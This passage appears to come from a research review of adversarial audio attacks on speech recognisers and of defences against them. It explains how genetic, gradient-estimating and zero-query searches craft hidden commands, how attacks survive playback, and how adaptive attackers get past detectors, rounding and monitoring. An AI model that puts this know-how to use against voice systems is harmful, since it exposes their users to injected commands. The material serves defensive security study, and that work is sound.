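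Genetic search is also easy to run in parallel. The 100 candidates in a generation do not depend on one another, so an attacker can submit them together and wait for 3,000 rounds of answers rather than 300,000. NES has the same advantage. In Occam, each new recording depends on whether the previous one succeeded, so its 30,000 queries must run in sequence. If each answer took a second, Occam would need more than eight hours, while the genetic attack would need 50 minutes despite using ten times as many queries. Running queries in parallel does not reduce what the attacker pays for them, and a service that limits how fast customers can submit audio would remove the time savings.

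Genetic search is also simple. As Alzantot and colleagues point out, the attacker does not have to train a substitute model or know the target's design. A first version of the attack needs little more than a way to add noise, mix recordings and read a score. This makes genetic search useful for checking whether a new kind of target is vulnerable, even if a later attack uses fewer queries.

### Attacks with few queries or none

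NP-Attack, by Biolková and Nguyen, needs only transcripts and can succeed after about 100 queries. It treats the noise as a direction θ multiplied by a loudness λ, and defines

g(θ) = the smallest λ at which the transcript changes.

The attacker measures g for a few random directions by raising the loudness in steps until the transcript changes, then narrowing down the exact point with a binary search. The attacker uses these measurements to train a small neural network, the neural predictor, to estimate g for untried directions. Because the attacker owns this network, they can use its gradients to find a direction in which very quiet noise should be enough to change the transcript. The attacker measures g there, adds the result to the training data and repeats.

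Biolková and Nguyen tested NP-Attack against a transformer-based recogniser, using 100 LibriSpeech recordings. With 5,000 queries, the peak of the noise averaged 29.4 dB below the peak of the speech. SignOpt, an earlier attack, reached 29.3 dB, so NP-Attack's main advantage was that it succeeded sooner.

The figure of 100 queries applies to the loosest noise limit, which lets each sample change by 10% of the maximum amplitude, or about 3,277 steps in 16-bit audio. The first genetic attack on keywords allowed 255 steps. If each direction takes ten queries to measure, 100 queries cover only ten directions, so the low query count is probably due more to the loud noise than to the predictor.

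The other condition is that any change to the transcript counts as a success. When Biolková and Nguyen required more words to be wrong, the success rate fell. They left targeted attacks to future work, and the method does not extend to them easily. Louder noise along almost any direction will eventually cause some error, but almost never produce "open the door". For a targeted attack, g would be undefined in nearly every direction, so the predictor would have nothing to learn from.

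ZQ-Attack, by Fang and colleagues, is targeted and sends no queries to the target while it creates the recording. The attacker uses several surrogate recognisers, with full access to their gradients. The attack first adds synthetic speech of the target command to an ordinary recording, at the lowest volume that still makes all the surrogates return the command. It then adjusts the added sound using one surrogate after another, in a new random order each time, and at each step uses information from the earlier ones. The surrogates include convolutional networks, which are good at local detail, and transformers, which are better at using context from the whole recording.

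Fang and colleagues report success in every test on four online speech services and 16 open-source recognisers. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 21.91 dB for the services and 19.67 dB for the recognisers. Both are higher than Occam's average of 14.37 dB, although the services and recordings differ.

The attack needs no queries, but it works only if noise that fools the surrogates also fools the target. Earlier attempts to transfer attacks between speech recognisers often failed. Fang and colleagues put the success rate of TransAudio, an earlier zero-query attack, at about 30%. Khare and colleagues found that even untargeted examples lost much of their effect when transferred. Recordings evolved against DeepSpeech caused an average of 1.9 word errors on Kaldi, while those evolved against Kaldi itself caused at least 3.9.

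ZQ-Attack's results suggest that a varied set of surrogates can overcome much of this problem, at least for the systems Fang and colleagues tested. The attacker still has to obtain those models and run the search on them. If the target differs from all of them, the attacker has no target scores to help correct the recording and will discover the failure only when using it.

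## Would a listener notice, and does the attack survive playback through the air?

Listening tests suggest that people usually still hear the original words after a genetic search has altered a recording, but the evidence that they don't notice the added noise is much weaker. In some uses, the attack must also work when the recording is played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Researchers with white-box access have achieved this, with difficulty, but there appears to be no published demonstration of a genetic score-only attack that does so.

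### The similarity figures on one scale

The similarity figures from Taori et al., Khare et al., and Carlini and Wagner look close but represent very different amounts of noise. The first two papers report correlations. Carlini and Wagner describe their recordings as over 99.9% similar to the originals, a figure that Taori et al. also list as a correlation.

Let S be the power of the speech and N the power of the noise. If the two are uncorrelated, the altered recording has power S + N, and its covariance with the original is S. The correlation is therefore

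r = S / √(S · (S + N)) = 1 / √(1 + N/S),

which gives

N/S = 1/r² − 1.

For r = 0.946, the mean that Taori and colleagues report, 1/r² is 1.117, so the noise has 11.7% of the speech's power and the SNR is 9.3 dB. The other figures convert in the same way:

| Attack | Correlation | Noise power / speech power | Implied SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | 0.946 | 11.7% | 9.3 dB |
| Khare and colleagues, lower figure | 0.97 | 6.3% | 12.0 dB |
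| Khare and colleagues, higher figure | 0.98 | 4.1% | 13.8 dB |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.999 | 0.2% | 27.0 dB |

Relative to the speech, the noise of Taori and colleagues has nearly sixty times the power of Carlini and Wagner's.

The conversion assumes that the noise is uncorrelated with the speech. That is reasonable for random mutations, although selection could favour noise that happens to cancel part of the speech. The conversion can also overstate the SNR because correlation stays the same when a whole recording gets louder or quieter. Halving the volume leaves the correlation at 1, but the difference between the two recordings counts as noise with a quarter of the speech's power, which is an SNR of 6 dB. The conversion can understate the SNR only slightly. For a single recording with a correlation of 0.946, the SNR cannot be above 9.8 dB, whatever the noise looks like.

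Averaging is a bigger problem, because the 94.6% apparently covers all 100 attacks, including the 65 failures, which ran longest and so probably collected the most noise. The noise in the successful recordings may be quieter than 9 dB suggests. Wang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.99 for MGSA, their gradient-estimating attack, but a correlation that rounds to 0.99 can mean anything from 15 to 20 dB.

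Carlini and Wagner's own figure of −31 dB compares peaks, so it does not contradict the 27 dB in the table. Speech, unlike steady noise, has brief peaks far above its average level, so noise looks quieter when peaks are compared. In their comparison of attacks, Taori and colleagues also list 89% for Alzantot and colleagues beside the two correlations, but that number comes from a listening test and is not comparable with them.

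### Why level alone is a poor guide

Two noises with the same power can differ greatly in how easily people hear them. The difference depends partly on frequency, which is why Taori and colleagues filtered their mutations, and partly on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, built masking into a white-box attack. They cut the original recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples and look for maskers in each. A masker is a local peak in the spectrum that is loud enough to hear in silence and is the strongest sound within half a Bark, a unit of frequency based on hearing. Each masker raises the threshold of hearing around it, less and less with distance. Adding these effects to the threshold in silence gives a limit θ(k)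 for every frequency k. The attack then minimises the usual loss for the target phrase plus a multiple of

the average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the level of the noise in decibels. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, noise at 38 dB costs nothing and noise at 46 dB costs 6. The search can therefore put fairly powerful noise under loud speech sounds while it removes faint noise from the gaps between words.

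Taori and colleagues did nothing beyond their filter to make the noise harder to hear. Khare and colleagues came closer by penalising changes to the MFCC features, whose bands follow human hearing, but those features contain no masking threshold. A genetic algorithm could use a masking threshold without extra queries, because the attacker can calculate the penalty from the original recording and the noise alone.

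Peak limits measure audibility no better than power does. *WaveGuard* (2021) describes noise with a peak of 500 on the 16-bit scale as "fairly perceptible". The genetic and particle swarm attacks on keywords had limits of 255 and 800, which fall on either side of that peak, but audibility also depends on the frequencies of the noise and the speech around it.

Within one type of noise, the noise level predicts how people rate a recording. In *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on systems that identify speakers, listeners' scores improved steadily as the noise became quieter. Comparing different types of noise is harder. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) checked existing measures against the judgements of 200 volunteers, using six types of alteration, and concluded that music needs a measure closer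 to human hearing.

### What did the listeners hear?

"People don't notice the attack" can mean that they still understand the original words, that they don't hear the target phrase, or that they don't hear any noise. The listening studies tested some of these claims more thoroughly than others.

Alzantot and colleagues asked 23 people to label successful adversarial clips, without telling them the original or target word, and collected 1,500 labels. Khare and colleagues gave 27 people 24 clips each. The participants wrote down what they heard, rated the effort it took, and judged whether the audio was natural. Khare and colleagues based their results on 225 data points, about a third of the 648 possible, and did not explain the gap.

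In two studies of white-box attacks, researchers asked listeners more directly about noise. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each 20 tasks to do with headphones on. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid commands in music and had 25 people listen to each of six clips.

| Study | Original words | Target phrase | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
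| Alzantot and colleagues | 89% of labels | 0.6% of labels | Not asked |
| Khare and colleagues | 1.5 wrong words on average | Not reported | 27% heard ticks |
| Qin and colleagues, with masking | Not asked | Not asked | 23%, against 19% for clean audio |
| Qin and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's method | Not asked | Not asked | 66%, against 19% for clean audio |
| Yakura and Sakuma | Not asked | Nobody named it unprompted | 32–56%, depending on the clip |

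The percentages in Alzantot et al. and Khare et al. are more likely shares of answers than of participants, because 89% of 23 people is 20.5 and 27% of 27 people is 7.3. Both papers describe them as shares of participants.

There is good evidence that the original words stay intelligible, at least for single words. In the study by Alzantot and colleagues, another 9.4% of the labels named some other word, but the noise may not have caused all of these errors. Nobody labelled the unaltered clips for comparison, and some were probably unclear from the start because volunteers had recorded them. Khare and colleagues also lack this comparison for their figure of 1.5 wrong words, but more than 80% of their participants reported needing little or no effort to understand the speech.

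It is also fairly clear that people do not hear the target. It received 0.6% of the labels, less than the 1.1% or so it would have received if listeners had spread their mistakes evenly over the nine wrong keywords. Yakura and Sakuma showed people a list of eight phrases that included the target. At most 8% chose it, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, and most said they couldn't tell.

Whether people hear the noise is much less certain. Khare and colleagues found that participants told original from altered clips only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. That result is hard to reconcile with the 27% who heard ticks, unless people report ticks in unaltered recordings about as often. This attack should produce ticks, because its mutations change scattered samples, and a sudden change to a single sample sounds like a click.

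Qin and colleagues' listeners heard noise in two thirds of the recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method and in a fifth of the clean ones. If the attack recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) anywhere near 27 dB, the noise in the genetic attacks, at 9 to 14 dB, should be plainly audible to most people. The inference is loose because Qin and colleagues remade the attack recordings for Lingvo, an attention-based recogniser, and did not report their SNR. Taori and colleagues describe the noise in their introduction as almost undetectable, but they ran no listening test.

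Results also depend on the design of the listening test. People hardly noticed Qin and colleagues' masked noise when they heard one clip alone. When they heard the clean and masked versions side by side, 66% picked the clean one as more natural, where guessing would give 50%. Yakura and Sakuma played no original for comparison. In one of their clips the noise was almost as powerful as the music (0.2 dB), yet only 48% of listeners reported anything abnormal. Many comments on their clips were about sound quality, such as a bad phone connection, so listeners may hear the noise without finding it suspicious.

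A stronger test of the genetic attacks would use MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), which *Dompteur* (2021) applied to speech, music and birdsong. Listeners rate several versions of a recording against the original, and one of the versions is an unlabelled copy of the original. Their rating of that copy provides a baseline, which Alzantot and colleagues and Khare and colleagues did not have.

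### What playback does to the noise

An attacker who uploads a file to a transcription service can ignore playback, since the recogniser receives exactly the samples that the search produced. A voice assistant receives something else. A simple model of what its microphone records is

y[n] = h[0] x′[n] + h[1] x′[n − 1] + h[2] x′[n − 2] + … + w[n],

where x′ is the altered recording, w is background and electronic noise, and the numbers h describe the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone together. Engineers call h the impulse response, because it is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click.

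When audio is played in a room, echoes mix many earlier samples into each recorded one. Sound travels about 2 cm in the time between two samples, so an echo whose path is one metre longer arrives 47 samples late. If echoes last half a second, every sample of the original affects the next 8,000. Speech remains recognisable because its features extend over many samples and recognisers are trained on recordings made in real rooms. The search selected the attack's noise for its effect in one exact waveform, without requiring that it still work after this mixing.

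A time shift weakens the attack even without echoes. The attacker doesn't control when a voice assistant starts recording, so the recogniser's frames begin at different points in the noise than they did during the search. Wang and colleagues point out that adversarial noise lacks the smoothness that lets speech features survive such a shift. This differs from the lag that Ishida and Ono studied, in which the noise moved relative to the speech.

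Noise above 7 kHz is particularly unlikely to survive playback through the air. A recorder that takes 16,000 samples a second has to remove everything above 8 kHz, and its filter usually starts to cut somewhat lower. Curtains and furniture absorb high frequencies more than low ones. Echoes are also less predictable at high frequencies. At 7.5 kHz the wavelength is under 5 cm, so a difference of 2.3 cm between two paths can make the sound waves cancel instead of reinforcing each other.

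Yakura and Sakuma restricted their noise to the band from 1 to 4 kHz, and Wang and colleagues later used the same limits. This filter would remove all noise above 7 kHz. Yakura and Sakuma chose the band because they observed less distortion there. They also said that devices cut sounds outside the audible range, but that does not explain so narrow a band, since people can hear 7 kHz. Neither group measured how much noise between 7 and 8 kHz survives playback, and a good loudspeaker and microphone may preserve some of it. The mutation step of Taori and colleagues probably scatters much of its noise across lower frequencies, so their recordings might lose less than the 7 kHz figure suggests.

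### How white-box attacks cope

The usual remedy is to include playback in the search. The attacker minimises the average loss over many simulated rooms, microphones and shifts, rather than the loss for one waveform, so that only noise that works in most of them scores well.

Qin and colleagues made recordings using 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 new simulated rooms. Recordings made without the simulation, by Carlini and Wagner's method or with masking alone, never produced the target transcription in the new rooms. Those made with it succeeded in about 63% of tests, but listeners reported noise every time. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and people still heard noise in 83% of the recordings. Qin and colleagues did not play any of the recordings through a real loudspeaker.

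Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech over the air, from half a metre away in a meeting room and also by FM radio. They hid the phrases "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google" in two pieces of music. For all six combinations of phrase and music, they found a recording that worked ten times out of ten, at SNRs from 0.2 to 13.4 dB. This slightly overstates the attack's reliability, because they played up to 500 intermediate versions of each recording and picked the quietest with a perfect score. Even without such selection, ten successes in ten plays would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

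Their simulation of echoes let the attack use much quieter noise. With only the frequency filter and random background noise in the search, "hello world" needed attack noise more than twice as powerful as the music, an SNR of about −4 dB. Adding 615 impulse responses from real spaces to the search raised the SNR to 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the two pieces.

The gradient-based state of the art still looks fragile. In March 2026, Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, attacked the open-source recogniser Wav2Vec2 with a small portable speaker and a laptop's microphone. The search combined masking with more than 700 simulated rooms, a filter for the devices and random silence at both ends of the recording. These are the results with masking switched on:

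| Simulation used in the search | Exact target phrase | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, rooms and time shifts | 40% | 0.09 |
| Without devices | 20% | 0.20 |
| Without time shifts | 10% | 0.24 |
| Without rooms | 0% | 0.87 |

Each row comes from ten plays of a single recording, so 40% means four successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The difference between 40% and 20% could easily be due to chance. The version without room simulation has a much worse WER, so the simulation clearly matters.

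Without masking, the attack had no exact successes in ten plays, and Protopopov was surprised that masking helped. The improvement may really come from longer optimisation, since the masked version took 11.5 hours to generate and the unmasked one took one hour. The search also tightened the masking only when the recording worked in every simulated room. Protopopov reports no listening test and says the result still sounds like noise.

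### Can score-only attacks do the same?

Wang and colleagues adapted the remedy to an attacker who sees only scores. They limited MGSA's noise to the 1–4 kHz band. During the search, they put a random stretch of silence before the recording and added white noise. They estimated the average loss from three random combinations of silence and white noise at a time, drawing new ones every ten steps.

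They tested the result in simulation, with white noise and time offsets, against six other attacks, including Taori and colleagues' genetic attack. MGSA had the lowest word error rate even without this training. Wang and colleagues attribute that to its quieter noise, which they consider harder to destroy. Qin and colleagues found the opposite in their own attack, where louder noise survived better. The comparison with the genetic and particle swarm attacks is also an unfair test of robustness, since those two had usually failed to reach the target phrase even before the simulation.

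Training made MGSA's recordings considerably more robust but required more queries, and the WER still stayed high when noise and an offset occurred together. The simulation did not include echoes, which were decisive in Protopopov's experiment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MGSA and the earlier methods have a low success rate over the air.

There is even less evidence on whether attacks made by genetic search survive playback through the air. Alzantot and colleagues fed their clips directly to the classifier and left playback to later research. Taori and colleagues also worked with audio files, as did Khare and colleagues. Ishida and Ono simulated timing, but not the effects of a room or loudspeaker.

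A genetic algorithm could in principle use average fitness over simulated rooms, but the number of queries is the obstacle. Scoring every candidate under three conditions would raise the 300,000-query budget of Taori and colleagues to 900,000, and scoring each one in 700 rooms, as Protopopov did with gradients, would take 210 million.

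## Which defences work against score-guided search?

Rounding or smoothing the audio stops most of the recordings that the first genetic attack produces, and simple detectors catch about nine in ten of them. But in those tests, the attacker ran the search on an undefended model and did not know about the defence. An attacker who knows about a transformation can often overcome it with louder noise or more queries. A defender can also try to stop the search before it finishes, or change the model.

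### Limiting and watching the queries

A rate limit is the simplest defence. If a service accepts 1,000 recordings a day from each account, Taori and colleagues' attack, which needs 300,000 queries, takes 300 days. Occam takes 30 days and NP-Attack, with 100 queries, takes less than one. ZQ-Attack sends no queries, so the limit doesn't affect it. An attacker with ten accounts can work ten times faster, and the limit also shuts out honest customers with thousands of calls to transcribe.

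A service can also look for the pattern that a search leaves behind, a long series of slightly different copies of one recording. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for such series on an image classifier:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each query into a short list of numbers. Its training gives similar lists to images that look alike to a person, even if one is slightly rotated or brighter.
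2. The service stores the lists for each account.
3. For each new query, it finds the 50 most similar stored lists and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, it closes the account and clears the history.

Two standard attacks, NES and the Boundary Attack, succeeded against this detector, but NES triggered 6,377 detections on average and the Boundary Attack 288. That is one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible when each detection needs 50 earlier queries. If an audio version worked equally well, Taori and colleagues' attack would use up about 5,900 accounts for one recording. Chen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew of the detector and disguised their queries, for example by changing each image's brightness. The disguised NES attacks still triggered at least 100 detections on average.

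Attackers may be able to open many accounts cheaply, though, so *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with earlier ones from all accounts and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping segments of 20 values and applies a one-way hash, which turns each segment into a number that does not reveal its content. The top 50 numbers form the image's fingerprint. Two images match if their fingerprints have more numbers in common than a set threshold, such as 25. Blacklight detected most attacks within six queries and reduced their success rate to zero.

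Li and colleagues left speech to future work. Fingerprints should work well early in a genetic search, when the candidates are nearly identical. If a new candidate differs from an earlier one in 0.5% of its samples, about 90% of the 20-sample segments stay the same, and the two fingerprints share about 45 values. At 5%, they share only about 18, unless the rounding removes many of the differences. *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks* (2023) proposes a lightweight framework that monitors queries to speech systems to recognise attacks before they succeed.

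### What does monitoring cost honest users?

Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, a customer who submits 1,000 recordings has a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Each alarm closes an account. A false alarm in Blacklight is less disruptive because it rejects only one query.

Speech traffic may also contain more near-duplicates than a random stream of photographs. A customer might resubmit a file to compare settings, or send thousands of calls that open with the same recorded greeting. If the greeting fills half of each call, about half of the fingerprint could match. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises detectors that compare individual queries, partly because legitimate queries can be unexpectedly similar. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms from such queries but miss more attacks.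 *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate under this trade-off. Customers also lose some privacy because the service must keep a trace of what they said, although one-way hashes reveal much less than stored audio.

Attackers who adapt to such detectors have beaten them. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) attacked four detectors, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' detector. Attacks that used the information revealed by a detector's refusals succeeded almost 100% of the time against each of the four, up from close to 0% against the best one. Three of the detectors protected image classifiers and the fourth a malware classifier, so the result may not carry over exactly to speech.

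Query monitoring works best against attacks in which each query refines an earlier one. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) describes a score-based attack on speaker recognition, which identifies a voice instead of transcribing it. The attack's queries are non-adaptive, meaning they do not depend on earlier answers, so a monitor built to detect gradual refinement may miss them.

### Rounding, smoothing and compressing the audio

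Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, repeated Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack on a keyword classifier and then transformed the altered clips:

| Transformation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| Rounding each sample to a multiple of 256 | 2.1% |
| Replacing each sample with the median of its neighbourhood | 2.7% |
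| Reducing the sampling rate to 8,000 a second and restoring it | 3.2% |
| Compressing and rebuilding the audio with an autoencoder | 8.2% |

Rounding (quantisation) lowered accuracy on normal clips only slightly, from 89.2% to 89.0%, and restored the original word in 63.8% of the altered clips. About a third of the altered clips were still recognised as some other wrong word, which would count as a success for an untargeted attack.

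Yang and colleagues' test favoured the rounding defence because they limited the noise to a magnitude of 5, which they note is smaller than the rounding step. If that limit is in 16-bit steps, such small changes make at most about 2% of samples round to a different multiple of 256. Alzantot and colleagues allowed changes of up to 255. If those changes are spread evenly over the permitted range, about half of the affected samples round to a different multiple, so rounding would probably remove much less of the noise.

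Results for speaker recognition suggest that the defence has to suit the attack. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) covers two score-only attacks: the particle swarm search of SirenAttack, and FAKEBOB, which *Who is Real Bob?* (2019) builds on NES. The figures are the recogniser's accuracy:

| Defence | Normal speech | Under SirenAttack | Under FAKEBOB |
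|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| Rounding | 86.8% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| Added noise | 89.2% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| MP3 compression | 99.6% | 90.5% | 32.0% |

MP3 compression barely reduced accuracy on normal recordings and stopped most recordings from the swarm attack, but few from FAKEBOB. Rounding and added noise worked against both attacks, but caused errors on more than a tenth of normal recordings. In several cases, accuracy was higher under attack than on normal speech, so the attacked recordings were probably easier to recognise.

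### Detecting recordings that change too easily

A service can also use transformations to detect attacks. If a clip's label changes after compression, the label probably depended on small details, and the service can reject the clip. In *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) tried six such transformations, both separately and combined by voting, on 1,800 clips from the genetic keyword attack and 1,800 normal clips.

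Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured how much random noise it takes to change a clip's label. Adversarial clips usually changed at lower noise limits than normal ones. They raised the limit in steps of 50 and recorded the value at which the label first changed. They repeated this with noise at all frequencies and in each of four frequency bands, then combined the five results with a decision-tree method.

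Both papers report precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The false-alarm rates below follow from that figure and the number of clips in each test:

| Detector | Genetic examples caught | Normal clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| MP3 compression | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| Speex, a speech codec | 88.5% | 6.0% |
| At least three of six transformations | 88.1% | 3.6% |
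| At least two of six transformations | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Noise flooding, combined | 93.5% | 7.9% |

Noise flooding's precision of 91.8% depends on about half of the test clips being adversarial. If only one clip in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would raise about 79 false alarms per 1,000 clips and catch slightly less than one attack on average, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Some of these false alarms would do little harm, because the classifier often mislabels the flagged clips anyway. Rajaratnam and colleagues found that it was right on only 40.4% of the normal clips that their two-vote detector flagged, compared with 92.7% of the other normal clips. Noise flooding also takes the most computation on normal clips, because they keep their label longest as noise is added.

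A classifier trained to recognise adversarial noise may fail on an unfamiliar attack. Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*, trained one on clips from the genetic keyword attack. It classified 98.4% of new clips from that experiment correctly, but only 48.8% in a test with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which is no better than guessing. The genetic attack used one-second words, while the white-box attack used sentences of up to seven seconds from a different speech collection, so the unfamiliar recordings may explain part of the failure. A classifier trained on both attacks was about 96% accurate on each.

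### The temporal-dependency check

Yang and colleagues also proposed a check for whole sentences, based on the fact that the start of a recording should produce roughly the start of its transcript:

1. Cut off the first part of the recording, for example the first half, and transcribe it alone.
2. Transcribe the whole recording.
3. Take the beginning of the full transcript, at the same length as the partial one.
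4. Compare the two texts, for example by WER, and flag the recording if they differ too much.

In one example, the full unaltered recording was transcribed as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and its first half as "then good bye said the raps", which differs in only one word of six. After a white-box attack, the full recording gave "this is an adversarial example", but its first half gave "thes on adequate". None of those three words matches "this is an", so the WER is 100%, because the noise produces the target phrase only when the rest of the recording is present.

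The check separated Carlini and Wagner's adversarial recordings from normal ones with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. An AUC of 0.93 means that the check rates a randomly chosen adversarial recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The false-alarm rate depends on where the service sets its threshold. The check needs no retraining, and it adds about 50% to the computation when it splits recordings at the halfway point.

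Yang and colleagues did not run the check on examples from the genetic attack, because one-second keywords have too little temporal structure. They tested it against white-box attackers who knew how it worked. One attack tried to make both the whole recording and its first half produce the attacker's intended text. It reduced the check's AUC to 0.607 when the service also split recordings in half. When the service chose the split at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording, the AUC was 0.889. An attacker who prepared for three splits reduced that to 0.785.

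### Rebuilding the speech

Purification replaces the submitted waveform with a newly generated one. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, reduced each recording to a spectrogram of its mel bands and used a vocoder, a neural network that generates speech from such a description, to produce the new waveform. They compared this with adding random noise to the input, on DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer, with the masking attack of Qin and colleagues. All figures are WERs in percent:

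| System | Normal speech | Under attack, against true text | Under attack, against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| With random noise | 14.7 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| With vocoder | 14.1 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
| Transformer, no defence | 4.4 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| With random noise | 5.6 | 98.7 | 26.4 |
| With vocoder | 5.3 | 37.4 | 100.1 |

The versions with random noise had also trained on noisy speech. Random noise protected the Transformer poorly, since the attacker still got about three quarters of the target words right. The vocoder removed the target phrase but recovered only part of the original sentence.

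These results apply to attackers who did not know about the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues also attacked a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 and its vocoder together. The attack still did not produce the target phrase (WER 93.0), but the WER against the true text rose from 37.2 to 97.6, so the vocoder no longer protected the transcript. All of these attacks used gradients. A score-only search would have less information, but its louder noise might leave more of a trace in the spectrogram.

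### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer creates adversarial examples as the model trains and teaches it to give the correct answer for them. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) notes that this usually reduces accuracy on normal speech and cannot protect an existing system without retraining it. Żelasko and colleagues add that the model may remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that its training did not include.

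Training on adversarial examples made by genetic search is slow because each one takes so long to generate. Samizade and colleagues needed about 40 seconds for each one-second clip, so a single pass through the 65,000 clips of Speech Commands would take a month. A developer has the model's weights, so they can create examples with a few gradient steps instead, but they then have to check separately that the protection extends to genetic search.

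Most of these experiments used small keyword classifiers or recognisers from before 2022. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks on newer multimodal models, which accept speech, images and text. It lists the lack of defences aimed at audio-visual jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safety rules) as an open problem.

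### What does a smoothing guarantee cover?

Randomised smoothing is the one defence here that can come with a mathematical guarantee. A classifier labels many copies of a recording, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If a share p of the copies receives that label, and p is above one half, no change d can alter the result as long as

|d| < σ Φ⁻¹(p),

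where |d| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the classifier can only estimate p, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

The protected range is small. Żelasko and colleagues used σ = 0.01, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. With that value and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.023, and changing ten samples by 255 steps each would exceed it. An attack outside the limit may still fail, but the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also doesn't cover a short delay, which listeners hardly notice but which changes almost every sample.

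Transcripts are harder to protect than labels because each possible text counts as a separate answer. If every word independently has a 95% chance of staying the same under the noise, a ten-word transcript stays unchanged 60% of the time and a 20-word transcript only 36%. The longer transcript falls short of a majority, so this formula gives no guarantee for it. A defender could apply the formula to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the transcript contains "open the door", but that protects only against phrases the defender thought of. Żelasko and colleagues measured word error rates rather than guaranteed limits.

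### When the attacker knows the defence

*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a paper on speaker recognition, calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it to beat a particular defence. Yang and colleagues ran adaptive white-box attacks on DeepSpeech with three of their transformations. The attacks succeeded 90 to 100% of the time but needed louder noise. The noise's peak rose from about 36 dB below that of the speech to about 10 dB below for rounding, and to 21 to 26 dB below for smoothing and the lower sampling rate.

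A score-only attacker may adapt without trying. If a service applies a transformation T to every recording, the attacker receives the score

s(T(x + d), t),

so the fitness already includes the defence. The 2.1% success rate against rounding describes recordings that Yang and colleagues evolved on an undefended classifier and transformed afterwards. If they had queried the defended classifier from the start, the search would have favoured noise that survives rounding. Rounding would still slow it down, because a mutation too small to move any sample to a different multiple leaves the score unchanged.

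A separate detector affects the fitness only if the attacker includes it. With a copy of the six-transformation detector, an attacker could subtract a penalty for each vote against a candidate. Each vote requires the model's label for a transformed version of the candidate, so one candidate would take seven queries instead of one. Rajaratnam and colleagues expect that attackers could evade their detector. The examples it missed had more of their noise at low frequencies, where speech is strongest. An attacker could therefore concentrate the noise there, although people would probably hear it more easily.

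Randomness makes adaptation more expensive. Suppose random noise in the service makes a candidate's score vary with a standard deviation of τ, and two candidates differ by Δ on average. To make that difference twice as large as its standard error, the attacker has to submit each candidate about

m = 8 (τ / Δ)²

times and average the scores. With τ = 0.01, detecting the gain of 0.003 in the earlier keyword example would take about 89 queries for each candidate, or 8,900 for a generation of 100. The true cost is probably lower, because a genetic algorithm can tolerate some mistakes in ranking. It also falls quickly as the search progresses, and a difference of 0.03 would be clear from a single query.

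Averaging also makes the attacker easier to catch through query monitoring. A similarity detector most easily finds repetition such as the same recording submitted 89 times, and disguising each copy would make the scores vary more. Combining random noise with monitoring could therefore make a service harder to attack than using either alone.

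## What do these attacks show about the robustness of speech models?

A successful attack proves that an adversarial input exists near one recording. The search can miss such inputs, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model is robust. Most of the genetic attacks targeted DeepSpeech or small keyword classifiers, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper.

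### What success and failure imply

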